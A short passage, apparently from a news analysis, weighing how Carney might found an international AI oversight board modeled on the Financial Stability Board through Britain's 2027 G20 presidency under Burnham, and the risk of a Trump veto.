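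Eleven weeks is a short time to found an international body, and Carney's next good opportunity may come through Britain, which chairs the G20 in 2027. The Financial Stability Board answers to the G20, so a board modeled on it could most naturally start there. Burnham has promised to make AI central to Britain's presidency. Carney would have to persuade him to include the board in that plan, and persuade Trump not to block it, since the United States is also a G20 member.
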